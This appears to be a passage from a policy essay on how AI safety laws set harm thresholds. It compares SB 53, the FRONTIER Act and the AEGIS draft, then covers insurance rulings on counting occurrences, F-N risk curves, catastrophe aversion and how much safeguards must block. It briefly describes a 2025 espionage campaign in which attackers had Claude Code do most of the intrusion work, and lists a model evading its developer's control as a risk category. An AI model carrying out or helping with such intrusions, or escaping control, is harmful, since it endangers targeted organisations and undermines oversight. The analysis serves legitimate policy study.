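In October 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, the AEGIS Act. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and the possible harm exceeded the amounts set in SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Press accounts give these amounts but don't quote the draft's wording on how to add up the harm, though Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft mirrors language in SB 53.

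As reported, the list of causes is shorter than SB 53's. It leaves out theft and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If an unsupervised AI agent defrauded 200,000 people, the scam could not lead to a suspension under this power, even if a court treated it as one incident, unless it also involved a cyberattack or an escape from control.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. One difference that supports him is that the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order directly under the FRONTIER Act, while under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has some reason to want that restriction. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that US export controls forced the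 company to halt access to two of its models in June 2026, and that the rules Anthropic is proposing would apply to companies like itself.

Critics of the threshold also object that no known incident has come close to it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, finds no damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths in the incidents that leading AI companies have disclosed. This objection is weak because the power is meant to be used before harm happens. The word "imminent" is a more serious problem. In Righetti's AI scenario, the yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker is about 1%. That risk is foreseeable and material, but a judge might well hesitate to call it imminent, and the power would then fail even against the kind of harm the threshold is designed for. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present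 or impending catastrophic risk", which is easier to satisfy, since a risk can be present today even if the catastrophe is years away.

The News also mentions a Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz on catastrophic AI risks, but gives none of its wording, so it is unknown how the draft would count incidents.

None of these bills had become law by 1 December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte. The original bill would have barred new state rules on the same subjects, but the outline she released on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The reported changes also cover incident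 reporting and AI systems that help build their successors, but not the single-incident clause.

Some rival bills avoid the problem of adding up harm but have to set other limits on what they cover. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which would have the National Security Agency review models before release for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with weapons. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but only those that happen outside structured testing and involve systems available to customers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The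 bill might therefore not have covered it.

### The EU's "large-scale" attacks

The European Union's AI Act instead defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by harms that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar losses and does not refer to an incident. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show compliance with the act, lists the risks that they must always assess, including "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks".

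Lukosiute and colleagues argue that this phrase could include AI-enabled growth in the number of smaller attacks. The Code gives some support to that reading, because its examples of how a model could increase the danger include "attack scaling" and lower barriers to entry for malicious actors, which affect the frequency of attacks as much as their severity. But "large-scale" could also describe the size of each attack, and most phishing is hard to describe as "sophisticated". Even on the broad reading, the phrase would probably cover thousands of automated break-ins but leave out much of the fraud that makes up the $500 billion baseline.

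The Code also lists harmful manipulation, which involves deceiving or persuading large populations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies such societal risks as a difference between the EU's rules and the American bills. A regulator might count mass scams as harmful manipulation, though the category seems intended mainly for political and social influence.

The table compares the texts. The last column shows whether a model's help to human hackers can count, since human hackers commit most cybercrime.

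| Text | Harm floor | Counting words | Help to human hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties or $500 million | "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" | Yes, against critical infrastructure |
| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None | Mostly no |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | "a single incident" | No |
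| FRONTIER Act as introduced (July 2026) | Same as SB 53 | "a single incident" | Yes, for cyber weapons, if the help isn't publicly available |
| AEGIS draft (October 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Reported to mirror SB 53 | Unclear |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | None | "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | Yes |

### How insurers count

Insurers and their customers have argued for decades over whether a loss counts as one event or several, because a policy usually pays only above a deductible, which the customer covers, and only up to a limit for each occurrence.

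On 11 September 2001, two aircraft hit the World Trade Center about 16 minutes apart. The developer Larry Silverstein, who held the lease, had about $3.5 billion of insurance per occurrence and claimed for two occurrences. Some insurers had agreed to a form that defined an occurrence as all losses from one cause or "one series of similar causes", and a federal appeals court ruled in 2003 that the attack was a single occurrence under that definition. Other insurers had agreed to a form that didn't define the term, and the court left the question to a jury, which decided in December 2004 that there had been two occurrences. Silverstein could then recover at most about $4.6 billion. The number of occurrences therefore depended on the wording each insurer had agreed to.

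The English case of *Lloyds TSB General Insurance Holdings v Lloyds Bank Group Insurance* (2003) is closer to fraud. The bank's sales staff had given bad pension advice, and the bank paid more than £125 million in compensation to about 22,000 customers. No customer received more than £35,000, and the bank's insurance policy had a deductible of £1 million per claim. The policy treated claims as one if they resulted from a single act or omission, or from a "related series" of them. The bank argued that all the claims resulted from one omission, its failure to train and supervise its staff. Two lower courts agreed, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, did not. It held that each claim resulted from the bad advice given to that customer, and that the lack of training was only an underlying reason. Each claim therefore fell below the deductible, and the bank could recover nothing.

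In another House of Lords decision, *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), Lord Mustill described an event as something that happens "at a particular time, at a particular place, in a particular way", while a cause can be a continuing state of affairs. A policy that groups losses by cause will therefore combine many more losses than one that groups them by event.

"Incident" in SB 53 sounds more like an event than a cause. On that reading, an epidemic that starts from one release is a single incident however long it lasts, and so is the spread of a worm. A million frauds that criminals commit with the same model are not a single incident, because they share at most a common cause, as the bank's 22,000 claims did.

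Judges applying a safety law would not have to follow these cases, which interpret private contracts. The parties also argued for whichever count paid them more. Silverstein wanted two occurrences to double his limit, and Lloyds TSB wanted one claim to clear its deductible. An AI developer would usually want harm counted as many small incidents, while a regulator who wanted to act would prefer one large one.

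### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group had used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

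Anthropic did not estimate the cost of the damage. Suppose all 30 attempts had succeeded and each had cost $40 million.

| Unit of counting | Number of incidents | Largest incident |
|---|---|---|
| Each target | 30 | $40 million |
| The group's whole campaign | 1 | $1.2 billion |
| Every attack that evades the model's safeguards in the same way | 1 | $1.2 billion, plus the losses other attackers cause |
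| All misuse of the same model | 1 | Every loss the model contributes to |

The campaign as a whole is probably the most natural unit, because the same people used the same tools for the same purpose over a short period. But the targets were unrelated, each break-in could succeed or fail separately, and the attackers decided case by case how far to go. A court that followed the reasoning in the Lloyds TSB case might find 30 incidents. The unit in the last row is too broad, because counting all misuse of a model as one incident turns a single-incident threshold into an aggregate threshold with no time limit.

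The number of incidents might never matter under SB 53, because people approved the main steps and a developer could argue that their approval was meaningful human oversight. A case in which human operators make four to six decisions and the model does the rest seems close to the borderline. The value of stolen information is also unclear. SB 53 counts intangible property, but a spy who copies a document leaves the owner with the original, so a court would have to decide whether the owner has lost anything.

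The FRONTIER Act's provision on cyber weapons might not apply either. Anthropic found that the group relied mostly on publicly available hacking tools, so a developer could argue that the model gave little help beyond what was already public. The model mostly added speed and labour, which allowed a few people to attack many targets at once.

### Reasons to require one incident

A single incident is easier to prove than harm spread across many small attacks. Investigators can establish when it began, identify the victims and add up their losses, whereas a 2% rise in cybercrime would not show up in the statistics. Causation is also easier to prove. Investigators may be able to see what a model did for one attacker in the developer's logs, but to show that the model materially contributed to a million frauds, the state would have to examine a large sample of them and estimate how many would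 have happened anyway.

The clause also limits the burden on developers. A law that counted every contribution to crime would cover almost any capable model, as would a law with a low threshold for a company's yearly harm. SB 53's findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

These reasons are strongest where the law punishes a company or stops people from using a product. A Secretary of Commerce should need a narrow and provable ground to suspend a model with millions of users. The reasons are weaker for duties to assess and disclose, which are most of what SB 53 imposes. Those duties concern foreseeable risks, so nobody has to prove what caused past harm. Estimates of aggregate harm are also no more speculative than estimates of the chance of a deliberate epidemic. Legislators could therefore require developers to publish an estimate of their models' yearly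 contribution to fraud without letting anyone suspend a model because of it. None of the American laws or bills above seems to do this.

A single-incident clause affects physical attacks as well as fraud. If someone used a model to make a toxin and killed 40 people in each of ten separate attacks, 400 people would die, but no single attack would reach SB 53's casualty threshold. A prosecutor could try to treat the ten attacks as one incident, but the deleted words "scheme, or course of conduct" would have made that much easier.

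### Laws that already add up small harms

Ordinary criminal law has no such gap for the people who commit the crimes. US federal law makes wire fraud a crime whatever the amount. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, treats some offences as more serious if they cause at least $5,000 of losses "during any 1-year period", and in federal prosecutions it lets the government include losses from a "related course of conduct" affecting other computers. Congress has therefore let prosecutors add up small losses to different victims over a year when the defendant is the attacker. The threshold is 200,000 times lower than SB 53's, which makes sense for a law that punishes a person who intended the harm.

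Developers are also subject to general laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, state attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws, and victims can sue for negligence. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws and state rules on how people use and deploy AI, though the original version would have blocked new state rules on catastrophic risk. The federal government can also restrict a model under a law unrelated to AI misuse thresholds, as the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models under export controls shows.

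These laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, and a lawsuit requires someone who can connect a particular model to a particular loss. A person who loses $10,000 to a convincing email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

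## Is a rare catastrophe worse than many small harms with the same total?

Suppose one danger causes 1,000 separate deaths every year, and another has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing a million people at once. Like Risk A and Risk B in the first section, they have the same expected harm, 1,000 deaths a year. A law with a single-incident clause covers only the catastrophe. Legislators can defend that on practical grounds, since one incident is easier to prove, but many people also think a death in a catastrophe should count for more. Nuclear engineers have argued about this since the 1970s, and some safety regulators have adopted an answer in their numerical limits.

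### F-N curves

Regulators concerned with accidents that kill many people often use an F-N curve. It plots F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people, against N, with both axes on logarithmic scales.

A hypothetical chemical plant has three possible accidents. One kills 1 person and happens once in 100 years, one kills 10 people once in 1,000 years, and one kills 100 people once in 100,000 years. All three kill at least 1 person, so F(1) is the sum of their frequencies, 0.01101 per year. Two of them kill at least 10, so F(10) is 0.00101, and only one kills 100, so F(100) is 0.00001. The curve can never rise as N grows.

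The curve also gives the expected deaths per year, which is the sum of F(N) over every N from 1 up. An accident that kills 10 people adds its frequency to each of F(1) through F(10), so its frequency is included ten times. For this plant, the sum is 0.021 deaths per year.

To set a limit, a regulator draws a line that the curve must not cross. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the general form:

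F(N) ≤ C / N^α

C sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. If α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer, which engineers call risk neutral. If α is 2, it has to be a hundred times rarer, which they call risk averse.

### Two industrial limits

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sets a frequency limit for only one death toll. According to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The standard comes from a political judgement about one place, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers decided, after improvements, that the risk was just tolerable.

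For individual hazardous sites, the Dutch criterion is F(N) ≤ 0.001/N². An accident that kills at least 10 people may happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills at least 100 at most once in 10 million years. The criterion wasn't designed for accidents that kill a million people, but extended that far, it would allow one in a quadrillion years, about 70,000 times the age of the universe.

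The table shows how far each risk exceeds these limits. The middle row extends HSE's point in both directions along a line with α = 1, and is not an official criterion.

| Limit | 1,000 separate deaths a year | 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, 50 or more deaths | Not counted | 5 times over |
| Line through the same point, α = 1, from one death | 100,000 times over | 100,000 times over |
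| Dutch line, α = 2, from one death | 1 million times over | 1 trillion times over |

The catastrophe fails every test. HSE's limit doesn't cover the separate deaths, even if there were a million of them, because no single event kills 50 people. Whether they appear on the Dutch graph depends on where the line starts. TU Delft starts it at one death, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes a version for the Dutch nuclear industry that starts at ten.

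On the neutral line, the two risks exceed the limit by the same factor, so an F-N graph can treat equal totals equally if it covers the whole range of sizes. The Dutch line is stricter on larger accidents, because the expected deaths it allows (roughly N × F) are inversely proportional to the accident's size. In effect, it weights each death in a million-death event a million times as heavily as a death that occurs alone.

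These limits apply to single industrial sites, and HSE warns that its own may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI model that people use worldwide is even less like a chemical works. The limits are also less binding than they look. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, describes a policy of not enforcing improvements when the only concern is how many people might die at once. In the Netherlands the criterion is a reference value with no hard legal force, according to NIPV, the country's public safety institute. Post (2023), in *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid*, describes national rules that replaced it in 2024 with zones around sites where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could do harm, but Provincie Zuid-Holland (2024) still tests some building plans against the old criterion.

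### Limits on each person's risk

Besides its limit on large accidents, HSE limits each individual's risk of death to 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have not chosen the risk. The individual limit applies however the deaths occur. If fewer than 10 million people share the risk from the 1,000 separate deaths, their average risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, which HSE considers unacceptable.

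The rare catastrophe and the frequent small harms give each person the same average risk, so both exceed an individual risk limit only if they fall on a fairly small group. If the whole world shares the danger, the risk per person is about 1 in 8 million in both cases, well below the 1 in a million that HSE regards as broadly acceptable.

TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing someone through a technical failure. If the maker sells 1,000 of them, a death in any given year is unlikely. If it sells 10 million, about 100 people die every year, although the risk from each car is the same. Harm from an AI model can likewise grow as more people use it, and a regulator looking only at individual risk would miss this. HSE accepts that a low average risk can still be intolerable when added up over everyone affected.

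### The case for catastrophe aversion

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference for less variation in the number of deaths when the expected number is the same. Their example is the American President and Vice President, who fly separately so that one crash cannot kill both. They also quote the economist Thomas Schelling on a family of four who must choose among four aircraft, one of which has a hidden defect. Each person's chance of survival is the same whatever they do, but Schelling thought they should fly together so that nobody would have to live without the others. Whether it is worse for deaths to coincide therefore depends on how they affect everyone else.

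A million deaths in one epidemic would also badly harm the survivors. Hospitals would have far more patients than beds, and people with unrelated illnesses would die for lack of care. Power, food and policing depend on staff who might be ill or afraid to come to work. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument about a 1-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million people, two thirds of the American population. He thinks losing that many people would be much more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200.

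Indirect deaths are a good reason to worry more about the epidemic, but that reason does not depend on any aversion to catastrophe as such. If a million direct deaths led to 500,000 indirect ones, the expected harm would rise from 1,000 to 1,500 deaths a year, making the epidemic worse on expected deaths alone. An analyst who includes the indirect deaths and then gives the epidemic extra weight for its disruptive effect counts those deaths twice.

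Irreversibility is a stronger argument at the extreme. The world would recover from losing a million people, about 1 in 8,000 of those alive, but not from extinction, which would also prevent all later generations from existing. Most people don't seem to see extinction this way at first. *The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports surveys of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, who wanted to prevent human extinction but did not think it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. For smaller events, the argument is mostly about learning. A country that loses 1,000 people a year to some cause can try a remedy and see whether fewer die the next year. With a single catastrophe that kills a million, it may get no feedback until the deaths have happened.

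### The dismal theorem

An earlier section left open how to decide when a tail is so fat that expected harm has no finite value. The economist Martin Weitzman took up a version of this problem in 2009, in work on climate change. He argued that cost-benefit analysis can break down when a risk has a fat tail, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The theorem depends on how much a dollar is worth to someone who has lost nearly everything. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar rises as income falls, for example in proportion to 1 divided by income squared. A dollar is then worth 100 times as much to a society that has lost 90% of its income, and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99%. The expected value of carrying one more dollar into an uncertain future is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its probability. If each tenfold deeper collapse is at most 100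 times rarer, each step adds at least as much as the one before, so the sum is infinite and, taken literally, would justify any sacrifice today.

William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the conclusion depends on assuming that the value of a dollar rises without limit as income approaches zero. Under that assumption, society should pay almost anything to avoid even the tiniest chance of total ruin, and no society does this. Rheinberger and Treich report that most of the debate has been about this assumption.

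Nordhaus seems right that the infinite answer comes from the model, but his reply doesn't remove the uncertainty. Capping the worst outcome makes the sum finite, but its size depends on the cap, as it did for the power law fitted to past epidemics. The probability that an event exceeds a given size avoids this problem because it exists for any distribution, even when the mean does not. This gives a regulator a practical reason to limit the chance of large events directly, whatever it thinks about the moral weight of deaths that happen together.

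### The case against

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Rheinberger and Treich explain that a limit line judges each option only by its worst point relative to the line. Suppose the line allows accidents that kill N or more people at most 0.01/N times a year. Site P has one possible accident, which kills 100 people once in 9,000 years. P fails because the line allows such an accident only once in 10,000 years. Site Q can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, but it passes because its frequencies stay just under the line at every size. Yet Q has 0.074 expected deaths a year, nearly seven times P's 0.011, and only Q could have an accident that kills 1,000 people.

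Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility, which means giving each event a badness score and averaging the scores. This method can include catastrophe aversion without the inconsistency. A common choice is to score an event with d deaths as d^γ. If γ is 1, the two risks at the start of this section are equally bad. If γ is 1.1, the catastrophe is about four times as bad as the separate deaths, and if γ is 2, it is a million times as bad. A regulator who uses this method has to choose and justify a value for γ.

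Picking a γ above 1 raises the expected number of deaths. Suppose a government weights deaths in catastrophes four times as heavily as others and can fund only one of two programmes. One prevents 300 expected deaths a year from catastrophes, and the other prevents 1,000 separate deaths a year. With the weighting, the first programme scores 1,200 and the second 1,000, so the government chooses the first, and on average 700 more people die each year than if it had chosen the second.

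Catastrophe aversion also conflicts with fairness, as the decision theorist Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Keller and Sarin surveyed 53 people about a scenario in which 100 islanders are at risk from a fatal disease and serum is limited. A health officer can give everyone the same dose, so that each person has a 10% chance of dying, or give it all to the 50 northerners, so that they have a 5% chance and the southerners have a 15% chance. Expected deaths are 10 either way, but equal shares make the number of deaths slightly more variable, so a catastrophe-averse officer would have to give the southerners nothing. All but one of the respondents chose equal shares. Keeney's result assumes that people's risks are independent, which is false for an epidemic, so it is a weaker objection to catastrophe aversion about epidemics than about poisons or industrial accidents.

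The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues questioned in 1984 whether the number of deaths can measure an accident's social impact. A small accident can matter a great deal if it suggests that nobody has the danger under control. HSE gives the example of a 1993 canoeing trip at Lyme Bay on which four young people died. Parliament responded with a licensing scheme for adventure centres, although the historical risk was low. Similarly, if an AI model helped someone kill three people with a toxin, the public could react more strongly than to a year of fraud, and an F-N curve would not explain the difference.

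### What people say they prefer

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed surveys in which people chose between policies that put others' lives at risk. Of the 19 results they list, 13 show people accepting the more catastrophic option, three show aversion to it and three are mixed.

Jones-Lee and Loomes surveyed 222 people about the London Underground, and 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse. Slovic and colleagues found that more than 70% of several hundred students would rather reduce single-death accidents than accidents with 300 deaths, even though cutting the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10%. Exceptions include a study of 22 senior French officials responsible for local safety, who were strongly averse to catastrophes, and a study of nuclear accidents that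 also found aversion to catastrophes.

People's answers to this question change with its wording. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease threatening 600 people. One had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. 78% chose the gamble when the question described the results as deaths, but only 28% did when it described the same results as lives saved.

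The surveys are therefore evidence against the claim that the public demands catastrophe aversion, but they don't show that the public is right to reject catastrophe aversion. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. Rheinberger estimated a γ of 0.84 from choices about road accidents with one to six deaths. Applied to a million deaths, that figure would make the catastrophe only about a ninth as bad as the separate deaths, which is hard to take seriously. A likely explanation is what psychologists call numbing, in which people feel less for each additional victim. Respondents may also have been judging blame. Some told Rheinberger that officials were accountable for many small accidents, but that a rare large one was due to chance.

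### Can small financial losses outweigh deaths?

The two risks compared so far both cause deaths. AI-assisted fraud mostly takes money, so comparing it with an epidemic requires putting deaths and dollars on one scale. Government economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-87,500 chance of dying, the value is $8.75 million, the figure used in Righetti's estimate for epidemics. At that value, $100 billion in added cybercrime losses is as bad as about 11,400 deaths.

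Many people find it repugnant to let one person suffer severely to spare many others a small loss. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, in great pain. Rescuers could free the technician only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast. Scanlon thought that no number of disappointed viewers could justify leaving the technician there. If he is right, some losses are too small to count against a serious injury, however many people suffer them.

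The example doesn't apply neatly to AI misuse, because the technician is one known person who bears the whole harm for the sake of others. Before a model's release, nobody knows who will die in an epidemic or lose money to a scam. Suppose a billion people each face either a certain loss of $100 or an extra 1-in-87,500 chance of death. If all of them would rather keep the $100 and take the risk, it is hard to see on whose behalf a regulator would choose the loss for them. People already accept a small risk of death to save money when they drive to a cheaper shop. So small losses can outweigh deaths in this setting, provided the people who would lose the money are roughly the same people who would face the risk.

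The losses also have to be small for each victim. If fraud took the $100 billion from a million people, at $100,000 each, many of them would lose their homes or pensions. The harm would be much greater than if a billion people lost $100 each, though the dollar total is the same.

The thresholds in company policies and laws imply exchange rates between money and lives, though nobody seems to have chosen them deliberately. SB 53 treats 50 deaths or serious injuries like $1 billion of damage, which is $20 million per casualty. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats thousands of casualties like hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or roughly $100 million per casualty. The MIT survey put 1 million deaths in the same class as $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The highest of these rates is about a thousand times the lowest, so a risk that is severe under one definition because of its financial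 damage may be trivial under another.

### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues, at GovAI, recommend that AI companies set risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. For example, a company might require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing X by more than Y percentage points. The capability thresholds that companies use now are only a proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society can defend itself.

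Under one proposal, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how an AI's abilities lead to harm, and finally finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company uses to make most of its decisions.

In Righetti's model of lone attackers, each extra percentage point of STEM graduates who can make a virus adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic. If a company's limit were a rise of 0.1 points, it would have to strengthen its safeguards once AI helped about three more graduates in every hundred make a virus. If biology PhDs also improve and more people try, as Righetti assumes, the figure drops to about one in a hundred. The trial with 153 novices was too small to detect either gain.

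Because the estimates are this rough, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They also expect companies to be tempted to produce low estimates, and suggest that regulators check the numbers or require outside assessors. Thresholds still have the advantage that a company has to commit to a limit before it knows how its new model scores, and it can use the same unit for different dangers. Someone who estimates both biological and cyber risk in expected dollars or deaths can see whether one of them gets too little attention. Aviation has used risk thresholds for decades. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

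How a risk limit is defined affects which harms it covers. Koessler and colleagues want limits to apply to the absolute increase in risk due to AI, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. This favours including cybercrime, where total losses are so large that even a small percentage increase is a large sum. But they also say that mandatory limits may be especially warranted where single events cause large-scale harm and no downstream developer could be held responsible instead. Much fraud would not meet the first condition, although it can meet the second, since there is no downstream developer when a criminal uses the model directly.

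Copying a limit from another industry would not settle where to set one for AI, because existing limits vary widely. One review found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The number of models matters too. In a formula that TU Delft reproduces from work on Dutch flood defences, the allowed frequency at each site is divided by the number of independent sites, so that the national total stays the same. If each AI model had a fixed limit instead, the total allowed risk would rise with every release.

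### Which limits would treat both kinds of misuse fairly?

A fair rule should count both harm to fraud victims and harm to epidemic victims, and should not treat a danger as more acceptable because its harm is spread over many small attacks. The next table applies two illustrative limits to estimates from earlier sections. The first limit is $10 billion a year of added expected harm. The second is a 1 in 10,000 added yearly chance of a single event that causes at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The cyber figure is the estimate by Anterola and colleagues for public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, and the epidemic figure comes from Righetti's scenario of an AI system that greatly helps novices.

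| | Cybercrime | Epidemic by a lone attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Added expected harm per year | $67.9 billion | about $100 billion |
| Result under the expected-harm limit | 7 times over | 10 times over |
| Added yearly chance of an event that large | close to zero in the model | 0.9% |
| Result under the event limit | Passes | 90 times over |

The event limit alone would allow nearly $68 billion of harm a year. The expected-harm limit alone treats the two estimates almost the same, but it depends on the size of the average epidemic, which nobody knows well. If a weaker model raised the chance of an epidemic by only 0.05 percentage points, and the average epidemic was assumed to kill 2 million people, the model would add 1,000 expected deaths, worth $8.75 billion, and pass. If the true average were 20 million deaths, the harm would be ten times larger and the model should have failed. The event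 limit would have stopped it in either case, because 0.05 percentage points is five times the allowed 1 in 10,000.

Using both limits is therefore better than using either alone. The event limit is useful because estimates of very large events are unreliable. A regulator can support it for that reason without believing that a death in an epidemic matters more than any other death, and should be willing to relax it if the estimates improve.

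Another option is to score both kinds of harm with one formula. A Dutch committee on flood defences proposed keeping expected deaths plus three standard deviations below a national ceiling. The 1,000 separate deaths would score about 1,100 and the rare catastrophe about 96,000, nearly 90 times as much. However, the formula gives no finite score for the power laws fitted to terrorism and epidemics, because their standard deviation is infinite.

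A regulator could also draw an F-N curve of yearly totals instead of single events, showing the probability that AI adds more than a given amount of harm in a year. Murray and colleagues already produce estimates in this form for cybercrime. The regulator would need to set limits at more than one level of harm. A rule that allowed at most a 1% chance of more than 500 added deaths in a year would reject the 1,000 separate deaths and accept the catastrophe, while a rule that allowed at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of more than 100,000 would accept the separate deaths and reject the catastrophe.

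### Where benefits come in

AI models also have large benefits, and a limit that ignored them would rule out useful systems along with dangerous ones. HSE divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases. People may tolerate risks in the middle region in return for jobs, electricity or cheaper goods, but the operator has to keep reducing them until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Regulators usually require no further precautions for risks in the bottom region. The size of a possible accident also matters in the middle region. According to legal guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, the judgement of cost should reflect the danger of many people "being killed in one go".

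Koessler and colleagues would count benefits when setting the risk limit, so that a more useful technology is allowed more risk. Benefits are hard to measure. The shipping industry estimated its own benefits from company revenue and took its ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, but an AI system's contribution to science may never appear in its developer's revenue.

Suppose a model brings benefits worth $30 billion a year and adds 1,000 expected deaths, valued at $8.75 billion. It passes an ordinary cost-benefit test whether the deaths happen separately or come from a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths. An event limit would rule it out in the second case. Society would give up $30 billion to avoid 1,000 expected deaths, or $30 million for each, which is more than three times the usual value. That might be a reasonable trade if the true probability could easily be ten times higher than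 the estimate, and a poor one if the estimate were sound.

The people who benefit are also often not the people at risk. Someone who dies in an epidemic may never have used the model that helped cause it, and the company that sells the model bears little of the loss. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators are therefore the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, and that companies should set their own until regulators do.

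## What must a safeguard achieve against each kind of harm?

Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, software that blocks dangerous answers, and restrictions on who can use the model. Partial safeguards against a catastrophe are more useful than is commonly thought, and keeping the yearly harm from fraud under a limit requires more than is commonly thought. The common view, which is correct in some conditions, is that a safeguard against a catastrophe must be perfect because one successful attack is enough, whereas a safeguard against fraud only has to reduce the amount of fraud.

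### Blocking 90% or 99% of attempts

Suppose n people a year try to do harm, each would succeed with probability p without a safeguard, and a share s of them gets past the safeguard. The expected number of successes a year is s × n × p, whether the crime is fraud or a biological attack. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − sp)^n. In the table, p is 1% for both crimes, and n is 1,000 for attempts at a catastrophe and 1 million for attempts at fraud.

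| Share of attempts blocked | Expected catastrophes | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Expected frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | nearly 100% | 10,000 |
| 90% | 1 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% | 10 |

Each step down the table cuts expected successes tenfold for both crimes. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls much more slowly at first, because preventing nine out of ten expected catastrophes still leaves one expected. Even the 9.5% chance in the third row, if it recurs every year, becomes a 63% chance over ten years.

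So the common view is right if there are 1,000 reasonably competent attempts. Righetti's model of lone attackers instead has about five attempts a year, even after AI has encouraged more people to try, and nearly all of them are hopeless. With so few attempts, the yearly chance of an epidemic falls almost in proportion to s. A safeguard that removed 90% of AI's contribution would lower it from 1.05% to 0.24%, not far above the 0.15% chance without AI, which no safeguard on a model can remove.

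How much a safeguard must block also depends on the limit it has to meet. The next table shows how much of the added harm or added probability a safeguard would have to remove to meet the two illustrative limits from the previous section and a stricter one of $1 billion a year.

| Limit on what AI adds | Cybercrime ($67.9 billion a year) | Epidemics (about $100 billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of expected harm a year | 85% | 90% |
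| $1 billion of expected harm a year | 98.5% | 99% |
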